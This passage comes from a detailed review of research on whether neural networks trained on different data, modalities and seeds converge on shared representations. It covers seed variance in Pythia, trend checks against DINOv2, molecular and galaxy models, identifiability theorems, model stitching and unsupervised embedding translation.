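| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.045 to 0.023 | 9.3% to 14.4% |

The spread of 0.043 for the largest Pythia models corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.09 bits per byte, close to Kishino and colleagues' estimate of 0.1. Agreement keeps increasing with model size well beyond the sizes that Fehlauer and colleagues tested, but slowly. On the fitted curves, halving the spread takes between 32 and about 150 times as many parameters. In Delphi, the larger models also trained on more text, so size may not account for the whole decline in spread.

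Larger models make smaller errors, but a larger share of their error is specific to the individual run, so disagreement between runs shrinks more slowly than error. The exact shares depend on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

Disagreement also remained concentrated in tokens that were hard to predict. In the Pythia models, the spread shrank more slowly for these tokens as model size increased, so they accounted for a growing share of it. This fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that agreement varies across words. The spread was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

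Runs that differ only in seed make predictions that are different enough to be useful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging the outputs of many such runs can bring the loss to a lower limit than enlarging a single model can. Averaging would have no effect if the runs made identical predictions.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) found that the fine-tuning seed caused more variance in the predictions of larger models than smaller ones. Larger models' greater agreement after initial training may therefore not persist after fine-tuning.

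### Whether the phases extend to larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the public models at different sizes, not at different points in training, so their results do not test the four phases. They did vary the amount of training data for their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time and have up to 170 million parameters. They ran a complete learning-rate schedule for each amount of data. Beyond an early point, more data hardly changed the spread.

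This result makes the cause of slow reconvergence even less certain. The Pythia models' learning rate declines throughout that phase, so their agreement may rise because the training steps get smaller, not because the models train on more text. But the smallest Pythia models barely reconverged either, and larger models might still benefit from more data.

In another experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had runs share the first part of training, then gave each run the remaining data in a different order. On the fitted curve, sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the final spread. Sharing only the first 1.4%, which is as far as Pythia gets by step 2,000, would remove about 13%. If the curve also applies to Pythia, runs that were identical until the end of the sharp-divergence phase would still finish almost as far apart as fully independent runs, so the early divergence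 would explain little of their final disagreement.

There is better evidence that larger models learn in the same order. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of models of up to 12 billion parameters with simple statistics of their training text. As training progressed, the predictions followed the frequency of single words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. This order was the same across model sizes, random seeds and three architectures.

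Runs can learn in the same order and still make different predictions. In 18 models with 130 to 169 million parameters, the correlation between the probabilities that different runs gave to the same words was at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. But as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, a high correlation can miss differences that KL divergence detects. Most of the correlation could come from the contrast between common and rare words, just as a few broad contrasts can dominate CKA.

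A direct test of the four phases would require checkpoints from several seeds of a large model. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten suitable models with 7 billion parameters and identical settings. According to van der Wal and colleagues, these models differ in their seeds and have 21 checkpoints each, but the checkpoints are not public.

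## Finding where larger models do not agree more

Agreement between the predictions of different runs rises only slowly as language models grow. This slow rise is easy to mistake for a plateau or a decline as models become more capable.

Every similarity score has a maximum, so any rise must slow eventually, and a slow rise is compatible with full convergence. A plateau far below the same-modality ceiling is evidence against full convergence. A fall would mean that whatever makes models more capable also makes them less similar. Telling these three outcomes apart requires keeping the items, the score and the reference model fixed while capability changes. Some results that people cite against convergence vary something else, such as the difficulty of the inputs, and so don't show any of these outcomes.

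### The 2024 trend in newer language models

Koepke and colleagues checked whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported continues in newer language models. Using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, they fitted a straight line to 19 models from the 2024 study to predict a model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then applied the line to 36 newer models from families such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

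They measured how well the line predicted the newer models' agreement with

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is the agreement of newer model i, âᵢ is the line's prediction, and ā is the newer models' average agreement. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the line does no better than predicting the average for every model. R² can't be negative for a line fitted to the same data, because a flat line at the average is always an option. But this line comes from the older models, so it can do worse than the newer models' average, which makes R² negative.

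HellaSwag tests common sense, and Wikitext measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles. The other benchmarks cover science (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU), logic (LogiQA2) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The figures are averages over four sizes of DINOv2, with RSA and CKA calibrated by shuffling.

| Benchmark | Neighbour score, older models | Neighbour score, newer models | RSA, newer models | CKA, newer models |
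|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

R² can be negative even when agreement is still rising. Suppose the line predicts scores of 0.16, 0.19 and 0.22 for three new models, and their actual scores are 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18. Agreement rises at two thirds of the predicted rate, but R² is 1 − 0.0029/0.0008, or −2.6.

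There is better evidence for a plateau. Koepke and colleagues also fitted curves to all 55 models without assuming a straight line, and the curves for RSA and CKA flattened over the range of the newer models on every benchmark. On the last four benchmarks, models that beat the strongest older model, Llama 3 70B, did not agree more with DINOv2 by the neighbour score, so agreement seems to have stopped rising on those benchmarks. On HellaSwag and Wikitext, the neighbour score still rises roughly as the line predicts.

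Koepke and colleagues also tested recent base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from post-trained models, which were trained further to follow instructions or to reason. R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, it was −0.23 for base models and −1.11 for post-trained models. Each group's own average is a stricter baseline than a joint average, so some of the R² of 0.30 for the two groups together may reflect a difference between them. Since the old trend also fails for base models, post-training can't be the only reason it fails.

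The plateau may depend on how researchers measure capability. Developers can raise a model's GSM8K score by training it on more mathematics, which teaches it little about what photographs show. Agreement with an image model would then level off as GSM8K scores rose, even if it still increased with knowledge of the visible world. GSM8K was the worst predictor of agreement among the older models too.

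The short Wikipedia captions may also lower agreement. Herbst and colleagues used longer captions and found that agreement with an image model rose with MMLU accuracy. Their correlation pools weak and strong models, so agreement could still level off among the strongest, but the result is a good reason to repeat the trend check with longer captions. The trend check covers 55 open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, so it leaves out the largest systems.

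### Video and audio

Koepke and colleagues also compared language models with one video model, VideoMAE-v2, and one audio model, Dasheng, using about 1,000 items. More capable language models agreed slightly more with the video model. Agreement with the audio model stayed flat, with no sign that it had risen among less capable language models before levelling off.

They suggest that the audio captions are too terse. If a caption is only "dog barking", a better language model can't infer how large the dog is or whether it is indoors. The audio model could also limit agreement, as the smaller video models seemed to in Gröger and colleagues' test.

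### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, while others take the positions of its atoms in space. The main similarity score was the hybrid of CKA and nearest neighbours that Huh and colleagues had also tried.

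String models and coordinate models agreed more than the best pairs of image and language models had in 2024. The small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, which the string largely determines, so the two inputs contained much of the same information.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, models with lower errors agreed more with the most accurate one, UMA Medium. The inputs were simulated materials from OMat24, a dataset on which many of the models had trained, and the error was in predicting each material's energy. Because the models follow different conventions for energy, the researchers first subtracted the part of it that a linear function of the element counts could predict.

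Shared training data could explain part of this rise. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, and other models trained on OMat24 would tend both to predict OMat24 energies well and to resemble UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on these materials, training data influenced similarity more than design did. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to models of another design trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on an older dataset. However, agreement also rose with size among models that shared both design and training data. Shared data can't explain that rise, but the comparison covered only a few sizes.

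The results differed on OMol25, a collection of molecules unlike the materials that most of the models had learned from. Nearly all the models performed poorly, but their representations contained almost the same information, as measured by how well closeness in one model predicts closeness in another. A global score based on all pairwise distances was higher than on the familiar materials, while the hybrid score, which emphasises neighbours, was lower. Similarity between models now depended more on their design than on their training data.

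Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a low-information representation. The similarity measures show only that the models contain the same information. The evidence that they contain little information is their poor performance. The models may all encode simple properties, such as a molecule's size and the elements in it, and miss most of what determines its energy.

The collapse occurred when the same models were given different inputs, so it doesn't show that agreement falls as capability increases. It does show that models can have strong global agreement and still perform poorly. Their agreement on unfamiliar inputs may come from shared design and superficial properties of the data.

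### Galaxies

Astronomers can measure many properties of a galaxy without a neural network, so these properties offer a test of capability that depends less on benchmarks. In *The Platonic Universe* (2025), Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on telescope images and spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. The neighbour score generally rose with model capacity.

In a 2026 version of *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models with about ten million to ten billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them on astronomy. They trained linear probes to read three quantities from the models' representations: a galaxy's redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light), the mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

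Larger models predicted better, and models that predicted better also agreed more on which items were neighbours, even when one received images and the other spectra. Global agreement, measured by CKA, did not rise with performance. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern in their re-test on images and captions, and the objection that You and colleagues raised to that re-test applies here too.

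The correlation with physical quantities doesn't show that the models agree because they represent those quantities. Larger models might both predict redshift better and share more neighbours because they are better at registering a galaxy's brightness or apparent size. Comparing galaxies of similar brightness and size would help separate these explanations.

### Hard problems and late layers

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main analysis covers the 91 pairs formed by 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of these models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved.

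The researchers did not correct these scores for chance. They centred the activations and tested whether the difference between the groups was significant, but neither step shows what CKA score unrelated networks would get by chance. In the worst case, two unrelated networks with a width of 2,048 could score 0.91 on 201 problems. The actual chance level is probably lower, but without it one can't tell how much agreement a score of 0.897 represents.

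The hard and easy groups are similar enough in size that their chance levels barely differ (0.91 and 0.90 in the worst case). Smaller groups have higher chance levels, so the CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that all 14 models solved may only reflect how few problems there were.

The neighbour score, a better guide here, was also higher for the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584, so the difference is probably real. But it didn't occur in every subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower, at 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that few methods work in mathematics, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They acknowledge that this explanation came after the result and needs independent testing.

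The researchers attribute the general pattern to attention, which determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token. On hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly, which could average out the differences between them. The evidence is a correlation of about 0.4 in six models, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention changes the agreement.

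These results don't show that agreement falls with capability, because the same models were tested on both the easy and the hard problems. Agreement also hardly changed in a check that included two models with about 70 billion parameters (0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones).

CKA also differed between layers. It was 0.875 in those before a probe could first detect whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in those after. The researchers call this a generation gap, but it doesn't compare reading a question with writing an answer, because they took all the activations from the last token of the question, before the models had written anything. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

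### Untrained language models

The same study found that language models with random weights agreed more than trained ones. CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones, and the neighbour scores were 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. Width could inflate the CKA figures but not the neighbour scores, which would be below 0.02 by chance.

Untrained models probably agree because they all preserve superficial properties of the text. A network with random weights still combines the vectors for the words it receives, so two questions with many words in common will tend to have similar representations in any such network. Calibrating by shuffling wouldn't remove this agreement, so untrained networks are a useful second baseline for measuring how much agreement exists without learning.

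*Convergence Without Understanding* finds that agreement between models falls with training rather than with model size. It concludes that training drives models apart, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared design and shared statistics of the data. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because agreement between untrained models may reflect the words and length of the inputs, while agreement between trained models reflects their meaning. Total agreement could then fall even as agreement about meaning rose from nothing. One could test this by removing the part of the trained models' similarities that an untrained network predicts, as Cui and colleagues did with the part that pixels predict.

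### Run-specific blocks in large vision networks

The clearest evidence that agreement can fall as models grow comes from image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared networks of many widths and depths trained on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each design. It measured similarity with the unbiased version of CKA, so width alone doesn't explain the results.

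In the smaller networks, corresponding layers were similar across seeds. With every seed, the widest and deepest networks developed a block, a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. The representations inside the block differed greatly between seeds, though layers outside it still showed some similarity. The larger networks were more accurate than the smaller ones, even though they were less similar across seeds within the blocks. Making a 14-layer network ten times wider, for instance, raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 96.0%.

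Whether blocks appear depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the training images, narrower networks developed them too.

Inside a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variation between images, and CKA mostly measures whether two networks share that direction. Suppose two networks share 50 directions, each with a variance of 1, and each network also has one direction of its own with a variance of 100. Their CKA is 50 / (100² + 50), or 0.005. Without the two unshared directions, it would be 1. Two networks can therefore have a very low CKA between blocks even if they agree substantially about everything else.

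Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to a small group of images that cause unusually strong activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained with a different seed. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly, while a plain white image had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images when computing CKA made the block disappear in all three networks examined, and in one, leaving out 1% was enough.

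The fall in agreement therefore seems to come largely from differences in which background colour dominates, which has little to do with recognising objects. The 2020 study also found that probes predicting an image's category improved very little from one layer of the block to the next, and that removing some of these layers hardly affected the network's accuracy.

The blocks aren't an inevitable result of size either. When Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty for any one direction accounting for more than 20% of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy didn't fall. Other changes to training, such as starting from a network trained on another dataset, also weakened the blocks and made different runs more similar. Their 2022 study mainly concerns large networks trained on small datasets, and they say language models trained on much larger and more varied data need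 separate study.

### Other possible reversals

There seem to be few clear cases of agreement falling as models get larger, and the other possible cases are weaker. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found negative correlations on sentiment and humour, but they were mixed with positive ones and came from small networks. GPT2-medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, but a similar number. The fine-tuning seed affects larger language models more, but that finding is about their outputs, not similarity structure.

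Many studies compare models of increasing size with a fixed reference, so they could also miss or misinterpret a fall in agreement. If a language model agreed less with DINOv2 as it grew, that might be because DINOv2 doesn't represent something the larger model has learned. Two models that were scaled up together might still converge. Koepke and colleagues found the plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they leave scaling image and language models together to future work.

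## Deciding what partial convergence shows

The measurements so far fit at least five interpretations. The table gives the best evidence for each and a result that would count against it.

| Reading | Who holds it | Best evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards one representation, up to an information cap | Huh and colleagues | Better language models share more neighbours with vision models, and richer captions raise agreement | Agreement stops rising below the cap while both models keep improving |
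| Shared neighbours without shared distances | Gröger and colleagues | After calibration, the trend survives in neighbour scores but mostly disappears in CKA | Calibrated agreement on distances rises as steadily as agreement on neighbours |
| Shared relations at every scale without shared distances | You and colleagues | Larger models' spanning trees overlap more | Larger models don't agree more on the links that bridge separate clusters |
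| Overlapping worlds that each modality organises in its own way | Koepke and colleagues | With longer captions, agreement levels off well below the same-modality ceiling | Language models that read independent descriptions of the same images agree no better than image and text models do |
| Agreement from shared data, design or research habits | Huh and colleagues as a possibility, Koepke and colleagues for coarse agreement | Models of materials resemble each other more if they share training data | Models that share neither data nor design agree just as well |

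Some of these readings are compatible. As Gröger and colleagues point out, two models that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. Their hypothesis is therefore a weaker version of the Platonic one, and they present it as a refinement.

The readings of Huh and Koepke are harder to reconcile. Koepke and colleagues take the word "Umwelt" from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each organism lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of heat gradients or a bat's world of echoes. On this reading, two models could have equivalent information and still organise it differently, so supplying the missing information would not be enough to make them converge. As an extreme case, Koepke and colleagues mention writing out an image's pixel values as text. The text would contain all the information in the image but lose the spatial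 structure that makes images useful, and a language model would be unlikely to arrange such texts the way an image model arranges the original images.

Huh and colleagues could fairly reply that their cap on agreement also depends on each model's capacity. But this makes the prediction hard to refute, because a defender can blame any shortfall on missing information or limited capacity. To test the prediction, someone would have to estimate the cap before measuring the agreement.

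The researchers who proposed the original hypothesis have discussed the criticism with both groups of critics. Gröger's co-author Maria Brbić calls their response "very constructive" in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where she works. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, for engaging openly with their disagreements. Both accounts come from the critics, and neither explains what Isola and his co-authors accept or dispute.

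### What counts as the same representation

The readings also use different standards of sameness. Two representations can match in their distances, in their neighbours, or only after a linear map has stretched one of them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) argue that a similarity measure should ignore changes to a representation that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. For many models these changes are invertible linear maps, including the stretching that Kornblith and colleagues think a measure should count. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only right measure.

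This standard raises the question of whether a model's outputs determine its representation, which is called identifiability. If they do, two models that learned the same task perfectly would share a representation even if their seeds differed.

### When outputs are equal

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that equal outputs do determine the last layer up to a linear map, under certain conditions. The result covers models that compute the probability of output y given input x as

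p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ), summed over all possible outputs y′

Here f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input x, and g(y) is a vector the model has learned for each output y. Both are vectors of length M. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that a second model, with vectors f* and g*, gives the same probabilities as the first for every input. Then the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs, a and b, is also the same in both.
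2. The sum below the line cancels out of this ratio. Taking logarithms leaves f(x) · [g(a) − g(b)] = f*(x) · [g*(a) − g*(b)].
3. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs. With the M differences as the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L* for the second, the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = A f*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀ. Since A does not depend on x, one linear map relates the two representations for all inputs.

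A small example shows how much freedom a linear map leaves. Two models choose among "tea", "milk" and "wine", and each represents a context with two numbers. Model A's vectors for the three words are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Model B's vectors are the same except that "milk" is (4, 0). Both models use powers of 2 instead of exp to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Context | Probabilities of tea, milk, wine | Representation in A | Representation in B |
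|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The models always make identical predictions, and dividing the first number in A's representation of a context by four gives B's representation of it. But the context nearest to context 1 is context 3 in model A and context 2 in model B. So identical outputs do not guarantee full convergence as this literature usually measures it.

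The theorem also requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily meet this condition, but the ten-category classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested do not.

The theorem's more serious restriction for the Platonic hypothesis is that both models must have the same inputs and outputs. An image model and a language model share neither, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree. It also covers only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability in earlier layers as an open problem.

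Real training runs only approximate the theorem's conditions. Roeder and colleagues report that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### When outputs are nearly equal

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and models whose outputs differ only slightly can have very different representations. The proof depends on the probability ratios of all outputs, including very unlikely ones that hardly affect KL divergence.

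Suppose two models are almost certain that the next word is "tea". One gives "milk" a probability of one in a thousand and "wine" one in a million, and the other swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.01 bits, but with model A's word vectors, the first model has to represent this context at about (−10, −20) and the second at about (−20, −10). A linear map could swap the coordinates back if the models differed this way in every context, but usually no single linear map will fit every context if they differ in only some.

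Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can approach zero while their representations stay far from any linear match. In their construction, the label vectors point in different directions, like the numbers on a clock face, and the vector for each image points close to its label's vector. A second model has the same labels in a different order around the clock. As the label vectors get longer, both models become certain of the same labels, but the image vectors don't move. When they increased the length from 3 to 18, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

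The theorem proves that such models can exist, but not that training produces them. The closest real example in the study is a pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two numbers in the last layer. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every run, but one classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but their outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1). The pair shows that equally good models can be organised differently, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two numbers also leave little room for ten categories, so the classifiers might not have differed in this way with a wider layer.

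Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, which counts unlikely labels too. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, where M is how many numbers make up a representation. This bound is weak in practice because dissimilarity can't exceed 1 anyway. When M is 4,096, the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.0001. In their tests on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other in both outputs and representations, as the capacity hypothesis would predict.

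*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) examines the consequences for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, preserved these concepts better.

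The KL divergence between training runs falls slowly as language models grow, but this alone is not evidence that their representations are converging.

### Networks that work together or perform alike

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence from stitching, Lenc and Vedaldi's method of joining parts of two networks. In one cited study, a single linear projection from an image model into a language model was enough to perform well at captioning images and answering questions about them.

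Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that successfully stitching two models together is weak evidence that they share information. They stitched together models that had learned entirely different tasks from different kinds of data. Even random noise could be stitched to a network, as long as the noise came in clusters. The stitching layer presumably maps each cluster to the region the receiving network uses for one of its categories, so the noise for the digit 7 doesn't need to contain any information about what a 7 looks like.

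Models with similar structure do seem to be easy to join, though the converse need not hold. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, a similarity score closely related to CKA. In practice, similarity scores are also an imperfect guide to function. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites tests in which such scores failed to detect changes that strongly affected a network's predictions, yet changed in response to alterations that made no difference.

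*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) tries to make functional comparison more exact by defining similarity for a particular task. Two representations are functionally similar if neither adds information about the answer once you have the other, and testing this requires stitching in both directions. Clustered noise could still count as similar if the task were naming digits, but it would not if the task were judging their slant.

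*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes Smith and colleagues' result to a flaw in standard stitching, which ignores invariances (changes to an input that leave its representation the same). For example, one network might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. The two could be easy to stitch together using ordinary photographs, even though only the second would fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

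Networks can also differ internally even when their outputs match on every possible input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Each neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture.

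The skull network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through open-ended search, without a fixed target image. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same skull. In the evolved networks, single components tended to control meaningful properties of the picture. The trained networks spread control of a single property across disconnected parts, and changing one part could disturb unrelated properties. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation.

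Since the outputs match everywhere, untested inputs can't explain the difference. But the networks came from two very different search methods, so the comparison doesn't show how far two runs of gradient descent would differ. Kumar and colleagues present the work as a position paper, and they only hypothesize that large models are fractured in the same way.

### Translation between embedding spaces

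Translating between two networks' vector spaces without paired examples is better evidence of deep similarity. Huh and colleagues predicted that convergence would make such translation possible. A system with pairs can learn which vector in one space goes with which in the other, but a system without them has only the shapes of the two clouds of points. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well, so successful translation requires irregularities that both spaces share.

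*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a system that translates between text models in this way. It learns an adapter for each model and a shared translator, which together map the embeddings into a common space. The next table shows two tests of translating one model's embeddings into those of another (GTR or GTE). Optimal transport is a standard method for matching two clouds of points.

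| Target and method | Average cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GTR, vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTR, optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% |
| GTE, vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% |
| GTE, optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% |

The ranking is more informative than cosine similarity. For GTE, optimal transport does almost as well as vec2vec on cosine similarity but essentially never finds the right text. Finding one text among thousands takes much more than agreement on coarse categories. The ranking result for vec2vec still doesn't show that the original distances match, because its adapters can stretch the space.

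Koepke and colleagues object that unsupervised matching works only in restricted settings. They cite a study that matched images with text without paired examples, using two image collections with 100 classes each. This objection has little force against vec2vec's results for text models, but those results don't contradict Koepke and colleagues, who also found high agreement between language models. The dispute is about whether that agreement extends across modalities.

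*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports an even closer match between contrastive models such as CLIP. For each of three pairs of independently trained models, the researchers fitted an orthogonal map between the two models' embeddings of the same images. An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it leaves all distances unchanged. The fitted maps aligned the image embeddings almost perfectly. The same maps also aligned the text embeddings, although the researchers had used no text to fit them.

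For these models, distances do seem to be shared, which the theorem on equal outputs would not guarantee. The transfer to text is less surprising than it looks. Contrastive models learn to score how well an image fits a caption, by the dot product f(x) · g(y). Suppose two models give the same scores, and an orthogonal map Q turns the first model's image vectors into the second's. Then

f(x) · g(y) = Qf(x) · g*(y) = f(x) · Qᵀg*(y)

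If this holds for images that vary in every direction, g*(y) must equal Qg(y), so the map that fits the images must also fit the text.

These models are close to the contrastive learners in Huh and colleagues' idealised argument, and the result supports that argument where it applies best. However, the main test used photographs of pets. All the models had also learned from paired images and captions, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on images would match one trained only on text.

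### Shared data, design and habits

Models could agree because of how people build them. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could steer models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", the idea that some designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. If everyone uses the same few designs, that alone will produce some agreement, which is one reason to compare trained models with untrained ones.

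Training methods may also contribute to the convergence, since nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned by some form of gradient descent. If Kumar and colleagues are right that conventional training produces a characteristic kind of disorder, models could share that disorder without having learned it from the world.

Koepke and colleagues attribute the coarse agreement between image and language models to overlapping internet data. The overlap is more plausibly in subject matter than in individual examples, since one model learns from pixels and the other from words. People photograph and write about the same things, such as dogs, weddings and football matches, so both models would learn which subjects people record and which tend to go together. One could test this by comparing subjects that people often both photograph and describe with subjects they mostly record in only one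 form. If common human interests produce the agreement, it should be much weaker for the second group.

In Mehrer and colleagues' test, training networks on separate sets of photographs made little more difference than changing their starting weights, so individual training examples may matter less than their source. But both sets came from one collection, so the test doesn't show how much agreement would remain if the data came from unrelated sources.

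### Inferences from partial agreement

We can reasonably infer that image and language models share coarse categories, since this agreement persists in large galleries and after calibration. They also seem to share finer structure for some items.

Whether a finding about one model carries over to another depends on the finding. Suppose a linear probe detects whether a text is about medicine by computing w · f(x). If a second model's representation f* is related to the first by f(x) = A f*(x), then

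w · f(x) = w · A f*(x) = (Aᵀw) · f*(x)

so an equally good probe exists for the second model. With only an approximate match, the probe may still work, but someone has to check. Findings about a particular neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature are much less likely to carry over, because so few of these reappear even when only the seed changes. A claim about the exact distance between two concepts is also risky, except perhaps between models as similar as the contrastive ones above.

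A low average difference between two models doesn't justify the transfer either. One adapter worked for most objects but failed on zebras, and some student models copied a teacher's predictions but lost its concepts. It is safer to fit the map between two models on some concepts and then test the finding on others. Huh and colleagues themselves limit their argument to models that perform well on many tasks. They expect that a system for predicting protein structures might share very little with one for following motorway lanes.

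Inferring that the shared part reflects the world requires the most additional evidence. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree and still give the wrong temperature. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to hallucinate less if they are converging on an accurate model of reality, but only if the training data are diverse enough and lose little information. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. So even on their account, models could converge on something false if the data consistently misrepresent the world.

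Testing this inference requires a measurement that doesn't come from the models or from the text and images they learned from. The galaxy study comes closest, because astronomers can measure redshift independently, but it did not rule out agreement based on brightness or apparent size.
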